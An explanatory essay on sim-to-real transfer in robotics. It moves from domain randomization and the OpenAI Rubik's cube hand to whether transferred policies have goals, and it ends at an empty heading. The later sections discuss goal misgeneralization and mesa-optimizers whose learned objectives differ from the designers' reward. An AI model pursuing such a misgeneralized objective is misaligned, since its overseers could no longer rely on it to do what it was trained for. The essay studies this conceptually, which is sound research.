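# Transfer of competence versus transfer of goals in sim-to-real results

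## What does a successful sim-to-real transfer measure?

In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train a robot's controller wholly or mostly in a computer simulation and then run it on physical hardware. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a now widely used way to build controllers for walking. Robots that learned to grasp objects in simulated rooms also grasp them in real ones. Evidently, at least some skill in perceiving and moving carries over from the simulator to the machine. People who describe these robots in everyday terms also assume that the robot has a goal, such as getting the real bowl in front of it. Whether the results support that assumption depends on what the training consists of and what the published success rates count.

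### Training in a simulator

Roboticists call the trained controller a policy. It is a function that takes what the robot observes, plus any memory the system keeps, and returns an action. On a walking robot, the observations might be joint angles, body tilt and a depth image, and the action might be a set of target joint positions, updated many times a second. The function is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

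One common way to adjust them is reinforcement learning. The policy controls a simulated robot for an episode, a single attempt at the task that runs until success, a fall or a time limit. A reward function, which the engineers write, gives a score to each step, and the learning algorithm changes the network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The quantity that training pushes up is the expected return:

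J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, aₜ the action, R the reward function, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that varies by chance between episodes. The other common way to train a policy is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In both cases the score is part of the training procedure, and the policy that runs on the robot need not include a copy of the reward function or anything resembling it.

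Shi's Stanford lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* gives four reasons for training robots in simulation: the data are cheap and fast to produce, nobody gets hurt, the robot does not wear out, and the simulator supplies the true value of every quantity. For example, to train a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, generated 150,000 demonstrations, about 650 hours of robot experience, in roughly 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

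### The reality gap

A simulator only approximates the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and traces most of it to observation, dynamics and actuation.

The observation gap comes from differences between simulated and real sensors. Rendered images often lack lens flare and the distortions of a real shutter, and many simulators add random noise of fixed size to depth images, while real depth cameras produce holes and noise that vary with the surface. The dynamics gap concerns how things move under force. Real materials deform and their friction changes with speed, but simulators tend to model contact as rigid bodies touching at points, often with the wrong masses and friction coefficients. The actuation gap arises in turning commands into motion. A simulated motor typically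 delivers the requested torque at once, while a real one lags, has play in its gears, and runs firmware that filters commands in ways the manufacturer may not disclose. A policy can even earn a high return by exploiting such errors, in which case the skill it learns is worthless outside the simulator.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small while the reality gap stays large, if the policy is insensitive to what the simulator gets wrong. The reverse also happens. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot arm trained only on simulated demonstrations took over a surgical retractor from a surgeon's hand. It grasped the instrument in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones. A policy without the mask that marks the instrument in the camera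 image succeeded in 88% of simulated trials but only 22% of real ones.

### Randomizing the simulator

The standard remedy is domain randomization. Instead of one simulator, engineers use a whole family, indexed by a list of parameters ξ that may include mass, friction, motor delay, lighting, texture and camera position. Each episode draws a fresh ξ from a distribution p(ξ), and training looks for the policy with the best average return over the draws:

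π* = argmax_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return in the simulator with parameters ξ. The hope is that the real world will behave like one more draw. The best-known product of the technique is probably the robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's cube.

Transfer depends a good deal on what engineers vary in training. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a policy trained over random slopes carried a walking robot across uneven ground in a lunar-analog hall, where a policy trained over random friction sometimes fell. Training over a wide range can also weaken a policy. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) tested policies on a pendulum whose mass and length were hidden, with a second simulator standing in for the real machine. Randomizing over the full plausible range gave a return of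 about −749 (closer to zero is better), hardly an improvement on the −771 of a policy trained on a wrong guess. Estimating the mass and length from ten measured runs of the target system, then training at those values, raised the return to −344. Rizvi and Tomar argue that one policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They acknowledge that the test favored measurement, since the training simulator could match the target exactly once it had the right mass and length, which is not possible with a real robot.

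In the formula, the parameters ξ change the physics and appearance of the world, but the reward function R, which defines success, stays the same in every draw. Domain randomization therefore selects for behavior that keeps earning that reward as the surroundings vary.

### Teachers with privileged information

A policy could do better than average over the draws if it had access to ξ, which is possible in simulation, but on hardware nobody knows the exact friction of the floor. Teacher-student training works around this. In Shi's account, engineers first train a teacher policy on privileged information that only the simulator can supply, such as contact forces, terrain shape and friction. They then train a student policy to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can measure, often a short history of joint and inertial readings. Only the student runs on the robot. To match the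 teacher, it has to infer roughly how slippery the ground is from the last few steps. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on a real arm that pushes a box, and found that policies that received a running estimate of the dynamics did better than a policy without one.

Privileged teaching can also go wrong. Rayyan and colleagues used a scripted teacher that read the bowl's exact position and kept a counter for the phase of the grasp (reach, descend, close, lift), which the student could not access. The student's success in simulation stuck at 67%, whether it learned from 50,000 demonstrations or 150,000. It would start to grasp as soon as the bowl was nearby, and miss. Rayyan and colleagues then added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise, and simulated success rose to 83%. The robot now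 walked until the bowl was within reach before closing its hand. On hardware, across 30 trials in unfamiliar rooms, success rose from 56.7% to 73.3%.

### Who does the counting

Reports of successful transfer nearly always rest on a success rate, which is the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials. The alternative is to add up the reward on the real robot, but this is often impractical because, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, simulated rewards may depend on privileged data such as exact collisions. Experimenters therefore write down a criterion for success and check it themselves.

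For locomotion, success mostly means staying upright. In *SOLO* (2026), a humanoid walked a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route over stairs, slopes and grass. In separate tests on single terrains, a trial counted as a success if the robot got across without a fall, a policy restart or assistance. In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), success meant crossing the whole obstacle and landing stably without assistance. One policy, with no training on the real robot, succeeded in 10, 9 and 10 out of 10 trials on low, middle and high obstacles, and on 4 out of 5 mixed courses.

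Manipulation is behind locomotion but no longer far behind, at least for simple tasks. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a policy trained without real robot data moved named objects into or onto named containers in 79.2% of 120 trials across four real rooms. A leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data managed 39.2% in the same tests. (Door opening succeeded in only two of nine attempts, though hardware faults spoiled several of them.) A trial counted as a success if, within 900 control steps, the object ended up stably in or on the container for "a reasonable amount of time", which a person has to judge, and nothing unsafe happened first. Table tennis is a rare case where the rules of the sport supply the criterion. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, the control system of the robot Ace learned entirely in simulation, and Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who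 just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) describes the robot as sometimes defeating elite players.

The same robot behavior can produce different success rates, depending on which outcome the experimenters care about and count as success. *MolmoB0T* scores its simulated pick-and-place episodes both by whether the object was in place at any moment and by whether it was in place at the last moment. For putting objects into containers, the main policy scored 66.4% by the first rule and 57.7% by the second. In the 8.7% of episodes that make up the difference, the arm achieved the result and then undid it.

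*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also sets its success criteria from outside the system. It tested how well OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms in 16 household tasks, in a simulator and in a matched real setting. Each task had the same documented success criterion in both settings. The model sometimes turned a cap or moved a drawer without completing the required operation, and this partial progress did not count as success. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to wash a cup. The cup may still be dirty even if every motion goes as planned, so cleanliness needs its own observable test.

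The deployed *FetchMan* policy receives two camera images and some readings of the robot's posture, and returns velocity, joint and gripper commands. It keeps no memory of earlier observations. Its design includes no component that calculates whether the bowl has been fetched, even though the training reward and the hardware criterion are almost identical, with both giving a score of 1 for fetching the bowl. Training may have produced something in the network that does this calculation, but the 73.3% is no evidence of it, because the people who ran the trials computed that figure.

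### Two dimensions of robustness

A high success rate in the real world is good evidence of competence, the ability to bring about a class of outcomes under given conditions. Aljalbout and colleagues read it that way, but warn that two policies with equal rates can differ in how robust they are. Evidence of competence doesn't show who or what selects the outcome. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note from the AI alignment literature, separates the two issues for learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. In conditions unlike those of its training, such a system may break, or it may remain competent and achieve an objective other than the one its designers trained it for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralization. Because both failures score badly on the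 designers' measure, Mikulik proposed describing robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment, the match between the system's objective and the intended one. On this view, more robust capabilities are not always desirable, since a system with the wrong objective does less harm if it breaks in new conditions.

An ordinary success rate doesn't separate competence from goals. In the *MolmoB0T* kitchen, the policy put a mug into the brown bowl in all six trials with a less cluttered table. With every object on the table, it failed all three trials with the brown bowl and all three with the black one. A trial scores zero whether the gripper drops the mug or delivers a banana instead.

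Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities. In a comment on Mikulik's note, William_S suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new conditions, training a fresh system to do equally well on it, and using the amount of training needed as a measure of capability. The proposal shows that competence is difficult to measure separately, because one first has to say what the system was competent at, which already requires a view about its objective. A walking controller may also have no objective of its own, in which case it has no position on the second axis.

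Moving from simulation to hardware is the kind of change in conditions Mikulik had in mind, and a successful transfer rules out the first failure, at least under the conditions of the trials. There are two views on whether it also bears on the second axis. On the first, transfer shows that perception and motor control generalize, and talk of the robot's goal adds nothing that the trials have tested. On the second, a policy that reliably brings about a physical result in rooms it never encountered in training has a goal, and that goal is now directed at real things. Anyone who holds the first view has to explain why the *FetchMan* robot's behavior is so well organized around the bowl that it even walks closer when the bowl is out of reach. Anyone who holds the second has to show that the behavior is organized around the bowl itself rather than some pattern in the camera image that happens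 to go with bowls.

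## What moved from the simulator to the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube?

The robot hand that OpenAI used to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019 is an old system, but it is still a good case for working out what a transfer consists of. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) lists every input to the policy, the rewards, and the result of each hardware trial, so readers can check part by part what reached the real hand.

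### From a block to a cube

The hand was the commercial Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that pull on tendons. In the first stage of the project, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy in simulation to turn a block on the palm to a requested orientation. Once the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the system requested another orientation. Each trial's score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50. The median score was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. A policy trained without any domain randomization had a median score of 0 on the real hand.

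A Rubik's cube is harder to handle because its faces turn, and a face jams if a neighboring one is out of line. Irpan (2019), a robot-learning researcher, pointed out that the simulated hand could solve the simulated cube in July 2017, after two months of work. OpenAI didn't get the real hand to do it until October 2019.

### Which parts ran on the hardware

While the hand worked, three cameras photographed the cube, and a vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation from the images. A motion-capture system located the fingertips. In most of the experiments, sensors inside the cube, a modified toy, measured the angles of its six faces and sent them by Bluetooth.

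Kociemba's algorithm, a standard program, computes the sequence of moves that solves any scrambled cube. The system breaks this solution into subgoals, which are either rotations that turn the top face by 90 degrees or flips that bring a different face to the top. The policy receives the current subgoal as a target orientation and six target face angles, along with the estimated difference between the target and the cube's present state.

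The policy is a neural network with about 14 million adjustable numbers. It includes an LSTM, a type of layer that gives the network a memory by carrying a list of numbers forward from one step to the next. About twelve times a second, the policy chooses one of 11 small position changes for each of 20 joints, and a conventional controller turns these choices into motor commands.

During training, the policy also had a reward function:

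rₜ = (dₜ − dₜ₊₁) + 5 · [goal reached] − 20 · [cube dropped]

Here dₜ is the distance between the current state and the subgoal at step t, and each square bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards progress. Over an attempt at one subgoal, it sums to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a wrong turn loses as much reward as undoing it gains, apart from the discount on later rewards.

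A second network, the value network, learned to predict future reward from the current state. The learning algorithm used these predictions to calculate whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. The value network received privileged information, such as the exact position and velocity of everything in the simulator, which was possible because only the policy has to run on the robot.

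| Part | Where it came from | Did it run on the real hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network with memory | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Yes |
| Vision network | Training on rendered images | Yes |
| Solver | Existing software | Yes, as a separate program |
| Goal inputs | The solver's list of moves | Yes, with new values for each subgoal |
| Reward function | Written by the engineers | No |
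| Value network | Learned alongside the policy | No |

The real system still has to detect when a subgoal is complete so that it can issue the next one, and this check resembles the condition for the reward function's +5 bonus. But the check is outside the policy, which has no input for reward or success, so the check affects the policy only by changing its target.

The block-turning policy received even less information. Andrychowicz and colleagues accidentally left the block's current orientation out of its inputs, but they found that this made little difference. The policy did not receive the target orientation either, so on the real hand its only information about the goal was the rotation still needed to reach it.

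### Did the policy have the goal of solving the cube?

The solver caused an argument at the time. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that the hand relied on a ready-made algorithm and had not worked out how to solve the cube. Irpan thought OpenAI's video was too vague about this, but that it hardly mattered for robotics because a solver doesn't make the manipulation any easier. OpenAI's public account, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), does say that Kociemba's algorithm picks the steps, and adds in a footnote that the project was about perception and dexterity.

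Irpan is right about dexterity, but the solver matters a lot for questions about goals because it is the only part of the system that treats a solved cube differently from any other arrangement.

During training, when the cube's faces were aligned, the simulator set a subgoal of either a quarter turn of the top face in a random direction or a flip to a random orientation, with equal probability. When the faces were out of line, the subgoal was a flip with the faces straightened. The policy therefore practiced an endless random series of turns and flips, and it earned no extra reward if the cube happened to be solved along the way.

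The policy's inputs contain face angles but no colors, so they don't determine whether the cube is solved. Suppose someone turns the right face of a solved cube a quarter turn clockwise, then the top face a quarter turn clockwise, then turns the right face back, then the top face back. The cube is now scrambled, but all six face angles have returned to their starting values, so the policy's inputs can be the same as for a solved cube. The policy's memory could in principle track the difference, but no reward in training depended on doing so.

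In each measured trial, the hand had to scramble a solved cube using a fixed sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips, 43 subgoals in all. Akkaya and colleagues chose this procedure because a solved cube is easier to set up correctly, and they considered scrambling and solving equally hard. They counted 22 subgoals as half a scramble and 43 as a full one. The best policy reached half in six of ten trials and the full scramble in two, which OpenAI's announcement reported as 60% and 20%.

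These percentages are rough. The ten trials ended after 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 subgoals, so two of them only just reached the halfway mark, and one stopped a single subgoal short of a full scramble. In the two that completed it, the hand went straight on to reverse the sequence, for seven more subgoals, until it hit the cap of 50. The policy was the same throughout. It scrambled the cube and then began to unscramble it because the list of targets changed. (A separate uncut video does show the hand solving a randomly scrambled cube.)

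Newer systems still divide the work between a solver that chooses the moves and a policy that carries them out. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the policy on demonstrations that people performed by remote control on a real robot hand, so the skill of turning the cube did not come from a simulator. The hand completed 99.0% of 300 quarter turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes it was given, though these were the smaller 2×2×2 kind. The policy receives a label for the layer to turn and the angle that remains, but no color information. The deployed system omits a component that learned to predict contact forces and progress during training, much as the 2019 system omitted its value network.

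### Automatic domain randomization

In the block project, engineers had set the ranges for domain randomization by hand, with repeated checks on the robot. For the cube, they let an algorithm do it. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) begins with a single simulator and makes the family of simulators wider as the policy improves. Each physical parameter ξᵢ, such as cube size or friction, has its own range:

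ξᵢ ~ Uniform(lowᵢ, highᵢ)

For the policy, the procedure works as follows.

1. At the start, the low and high ends of each range coincide, at a value based on calibration of the physical robot.
2. In about half of the runs, the algorithm picks one parameter at random and sets it to the low or high end of its range. It draws all the other parameters from their current ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task in that simulator, and the algorithm records the number of subgoals it achieves.
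4. After 240 results for the same end of the same range, the algorithm takes their average. If the average is at least 20, it moves that end outward by a small step. If it is 10 or less, it moves the end back inward.
5. In the remaining runs, the algorithm draws every parameter from its current range. Both types of run supply training data.

Akkaya and colleagues measured how far this had gone by the average logarithm of the widths, which they called ADR entropy:

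H = (1/n) Σᵢ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ)

where n is the number of parameters. They tested the effect on the block task, with ten hardware trials per policy. Three snapshots from one training run, at entropies of −0.88, −0.14 and 0.13, averaged 1.4, 3.2 and 13.3 successes on the real hand. A much longer run at larger scale reached an entropy of 0.39 and averaged 32.0.

A policy with the same architecture and about the same training time, but with the old manual ranges, averaged 42.5 successes in simulation, slightly more than the 40.5 of the third ADR snapshot. On the real hand it averaged 2.7, about a fifth of that snapshot's score, a gap that the simulated scores did not predict.

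The transfer relied on calibrating the simulator as well as randomizing it. Irpan notes that Andrychowicz and colleagues had fitted 264 parameter values to make the simulated hand resemble the real one. For the cube project, the engineers improved the model of the tendons and calibrated it again. On a simplified cube with two turning faces, this raised the average from 4.8 to 14.3 rotations. Irpan argues that this helped because randomizing the physics in a simulator cannot add physics that it lacks. For example, varying the friction will not teach a policy about magnets if the simulator has no magnetism.

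ADR varied cube size, gravity, friction, motor delays, sensor noise and much else. As in ordinary domain randomization, the reward function and the rule for generating subgoals stayed fixed.

### Different results with the same goals

Three of the project's comparisons show how far performance can move while the goal stays put.

In the first, Akkaya and colleagues removed the cube's internal sensors and had the vision network estimate the face angles as well. The policy and the list of subgoals did not change. The success rate fell from 60% to 20% for half scrambles and from 20% to 0% for full ones, and the average number of subgoals fell from 26.8 to 12.8. On real images, even the better versions of the vision network misjudged the angle of the top face by about 14 to 16 degrees, compared with an average error of about 6 degrees for the sensors in the cube. (Irpan complained that OpenAI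 never made clear in its announcement that the 60% depended on those sensors.) Only the accuracy of the face angle estimates had changed, but someone who judged the hand's goals by its success rate would have to conclude that it had become less committed to turning faces.

The second concerns the 2018 block-turning policy, which averaged 18.8 successes on the original hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy on their 2019 setup, it averaged 4.0. They attribute the drop to changes in the robot and the simulation. Between the two tests, they had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and adjusted the torque limits, among other changes, mostly to make the hand more reliable. So the 18.8 average was specific to that policy on that version of the hand, and what the policy was trained to do had not changed.

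The third involves only the vision network. On simulated images, the network trained without domain randomization had an average error of 3.95 degrees in estimating the cube's orientation, compared with 6.52 degrees for the network trained with it. On real images, their errors were 128.83 and 7.81 degrees, respectively. Guessing orientations uniformly at random would give an average error of π/2 + 2/π radians, or about 126 degrees. The network trained without randomization therefore did no better than guessing on real images, and any policy that relied on it would have failed regardless of its goal.

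### More than a reflex

Even so, the policy did more than give a fixed response to each stimulus. On the real hand, it sometimes turned the wrong face by accident. The best policies usually turned that face back and then resumed the original subgoal, which the experimenters had not changed. If the whole cube slipped when only one face was supposed to turn, the hand usually rearranged its grip and tried again.

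Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these, but it could still perform several rotations and flips under each. They did not count successes, so the tests show that the policy can work under these conditions but not how often it does.

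There are better numbers for adaptation, all from simulation. Akkaya and colleagues timed each flip of the cube across 10,000 trials. After the first few flips, the average time settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than for the first flip. They counted only trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement can't come from the harder simulators dropping out. When they erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer, and then the times came down again. Changing the physics mid-trial had a similar effect and also caused more failures.

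When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adapted to the damaged hand. It never fell quite as low as in runs where the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that the policy's memory may already have settled into a state representing an intact hand, or that the policy had too little time to adapt to the broken one.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so any learning has to take place in its memory. In the earlier block project, policies without memory had a median of about 3 successes on hardware, compared with 13 for policies with it. But in a simulator without randomization, a policy without memory did just as well as one with it, so memory is evidently useful mainly when the physics is unknown.

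### What the probes found in the memory

Akkaya and colleagues used probes to find out what the policy's memory held. A probe is a small separate network that predicts some fact from the contents of another network's memory. Theirs predicted whether a physical parameter was above or below its average, so guessing would be right half the time. At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than guessing. After the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, they predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%.

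Akkaya and colleagues think the difference reflects what the task requires, since a heavier cube is not much harder to turn but a larger one is. The block policy, which tosses the block around, stored more about mass. Nobody had trained either policy to record these quantities. More varied training also left more information in the memory. Across four block policies with increasing ADR entropy, the accuracy for block size rose from 68% to 83%.

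A probe can find information that the network does not use, but the other experiments are consistent with the probe results. Erasing the memory slows the policy down, and the first flip takes about 5 to 6 seconds, about as long as information about the cube's size takes to accumulate. These results suggest that the policy infers some of the physics of the cube it is handling and acts on it. Neither the size of the cube nor the state of the joints is among its inputs, so the policy has to infer them itself.

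At every step until the subgoal is complete, the policy receives it as target angles for all six faces. A face turned by mistake shows up as a difference of 90 degrees, and training rewarded the policy for reducing such differences. The policy can therefore undo a wrong turn without storing the subgoal, so this behavior is weak evidence of a goal inside the network.

Akkaya and colleagues also sorted the memory's activity into groups, and they report that the dominant group shows whether the hand is about to flip the cube or rotate its top face. This is good evidence that the network has separate skills for the two moves. But the subgoal already determines which move comes next, so the memory would show the same pattern if the policy only followed instructions.

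Keeping hold of the cube is the best candidate for a goal that transferred inside the policy. No goal input specifies this. It comes from training, where the penalty for a drop was 20, as large as the bonus for completing four subgoals. The engineers' choice of penalty probably affected how much risk the policy takes to finish a turn, and whatever balance it learned transferred to the real hand, even though the reward function did not. However, a drop also ended the training episode, and with it the chance of further reward, and the hand can't turn a cube it has dropped. A network that avoids drops for their own sake would therefore behave much like one that has only learned grips that work for turning cubes. Telling the two apart would require giving the hand a subgoal it could reach more easily by letting go.

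## What separates a reactive policy from a system with an objective?

Whether the cube-turning hand had a goal of its own depends partly on what counts as having one. One approach is to look at how the controller chooses its actions and whether any part of it scores outcomes. Another is to ignore the controller's internals and test whether the hand's behavior makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. The two approaches can give different answers for the same robot, and hardware trials provide evidence only about behavior.

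### Five ways to choose an action

The simplest controller is a fixed reflex, which maps the current observation oₜ directly to an action aₜ:

aₜ = f(oₜ)

A robot vacuum that backs up and turns whenever its bumper touches something has a reactive policy. Reactive policies can also be very elaborate. The *FetchMan* humanoid has one, strictly speaking, since its policy keeps no memory of earlier images.

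A reactive policy with memory also carries forward a summary hₜ of what has happened so far:

hₜ = m(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ)

The student walking policies do something similar when they infer how slippery the floor is from readings over the last few steps. The same current joint readings can then lead to different actions on ice and on carpet.

A goal-conditioned policy has a further input, a desired outcome g that comes from outside:

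aₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ, g)

Many walking robots take a speed and direction from an operator or a navigation program, and the cube hand took its subgoals from a solver. Changing this input, g, changes the result even though the network stays the same. The policy may still be purely reactive, because it can turn a command into motor outputs without predicting anything.

A planner with an explicit cost function does predict. It uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to work out where a series of actions would lead, and picks the series with the lowest total cost:

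minimize Σₖ c(ŝₖ, aₖ), where ŝₖ₊₁ = model(ŝₖ, aₖ)

Here ŝₖ is the predicted state after k steps and c is the cost. Usually the robot carries out the first action and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control and have long used it to control legged robots. Anyone with access to the program can find, read and change c.

The fifth kind of controller is hypothetical, at least for robots. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that training could produce both a search process and an objective inside a neural network, without anyone designing either. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The training algorithm is the base optimizer. A trained network that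 is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. A walking policy would be a mesa-optimizer if its network had learned to search through possible footholds, predict where each would lead, and choose one by an internal score.

The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, not one the programmers wrote, so it can differ from the reward function. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and training would reward both equally.

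Their case was mainly theoretical. They cited networks designed to plan, and experiments in which recurrent networks had learned optimization algorithms, as reasons to think that training could produce a network that searches for ways to meet an objective. They also conceded that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. This matters for robots because most of the transferred policies described so far have no known component that scores outcomes. Any evidence that those policies have objectives must therefore come from their behavior or from how they were produced.

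### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate how much sense it makes to describe a system as having a goal. They compare two sorts of explanation for a series of actions. A device model is a rule that goes from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent model names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that the system is an agent:

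P(agent | x, y) = M_agent(y | x) / [ M_agent(y | x) + M_device(y | x) ]

Here x is the series of inputs and y is the series of outputs. M_agent(y | x) is the probability of those outputs under the agent models, averaged over the goals under consideration, with each goal weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. M_device(y | x) is the same weighted average over the rules.

Their experiments used a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each agent model had one of the balloons as its goal, and each device model chose each move based on the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. When a triangle took the fastest route to the magenta balloon, the agent models gave its path a probability about 940 times higher than the device models did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models gave the higher probability, by a factor of more than 200 million. A route to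 the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent models still gave it a higher probability than the device models did, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

The distinction depends on which description of the system is simpler, not on how the system works internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without looking ahead. The network is entirely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

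The answer also depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one test, a triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. Describing the triangle as a device explained this path better than describing it as an agent with a fixed goal. Describing it as an agent whose goal could change along the way explained the path far better than either.

The same problem has a more technical version. Suppose the device models include every computable rule, with shorter ones counting for more. Some of these rules contain a planner and a goal, so a device model can imitate any agent by including a description of a planner. The length of that description is fixed, and it limits how strong the evidence for an agent can become. Penalizing the rules for computing time weakens this effect, but the agent models then plan without a penalty, and everything may start to look like an agent.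 Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing the goals to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective, which seems to me the right word for any number that depends on such choices.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which the hypothesis that a system pursues some utility function U predicts its decisions better than chance:

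MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

In this formula, π is the system's actual policy, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is the information available for that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a family of hypothetical policies that contains, for each achievable level of expected utility, the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent the pursuit of U at every level of skill, with no further assumptions. The measure is the score of whichever policy in the family best predicts the actual decisions, minus the score of a uniform guess.

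In the main example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

1. With two options, the most random policies go toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β stands for the level of skill.
2. The best predictor of this mouse is the one that also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2.
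3. The average log probability that it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
4. A coin flip scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
5. The difference is 0.19.

For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best predictor is certain and correct every time, so the predictor's score is 0 and the difference is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The difference is also 0.69 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the measure reflects how systematically the behavior depends on U, regardless of direction.

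If U is unknown, one can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues computed both measures on a windy grid with a cliff, using policies optimal for their reward. As they widened the goal area from one square to four, MEG toward the reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the target is large, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy aims for it. The highest MEG over the class stayed at around 32 to 35. The policies all went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that assigned value only to those squares predicted their behavior better than the actual reward did. For a trained robot, this suggests that the objective that best fits its behavior may be narrower than the reward function engineers wrote.

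### Goals toward things a system cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero MEG with respect to anything it cannot affect. If no decision has a causal path to the quantities that U depends on, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, so it is the only member of Π_U. It predicts exactly as well as a uniform guess, so MEG is zero.

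Measured by MEG, deploying a finished policy on hardware switches its target from simulated to real states without changing anything inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues do not draw this odd inference, but it follows from what the policy's outputs affect. In the simulator, they move a simulated cube and have no effect on the physical one, so the policy's MEG toward the physical cube is zero. Once the policy runs on hardware, its outputs drive real motors instead, and its MEG toward simulated states is zero because they no longer affect any simulated cube.

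The theorem guarantees only the scores of zero. Whether the policy scores above zero toward the real cube depends on how well the goal predicts its behavior on hardware. The switch also depends on treating the two cubes as separate variables. It would disappear if a single variable represented "the position of whichever cube the outputs move", and MEG does not supply the theory of reference needed to choose between these descriptions.

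A second theorem from the same work applies when a policy affects the final camera image only through the final position of the cube. In that case, the highest MEG toward the image, over all utility functions of the image, cannot exceed the highest MEG toward the position, because replacing any utility function of images with its average at each position leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. This doesn't show that the robot's goal concerns the cube rather than the image, since the same ordering continues beyond the cube. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness toward its own actions, given a rich enough class of utility functions, and it would be silly to conclude that every robot's goal is to send the motor commands it sends. MEG tends to be higher for things closer to the action in the causal chain, so we can't tell from the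 highest score where in the chain the goal lies.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

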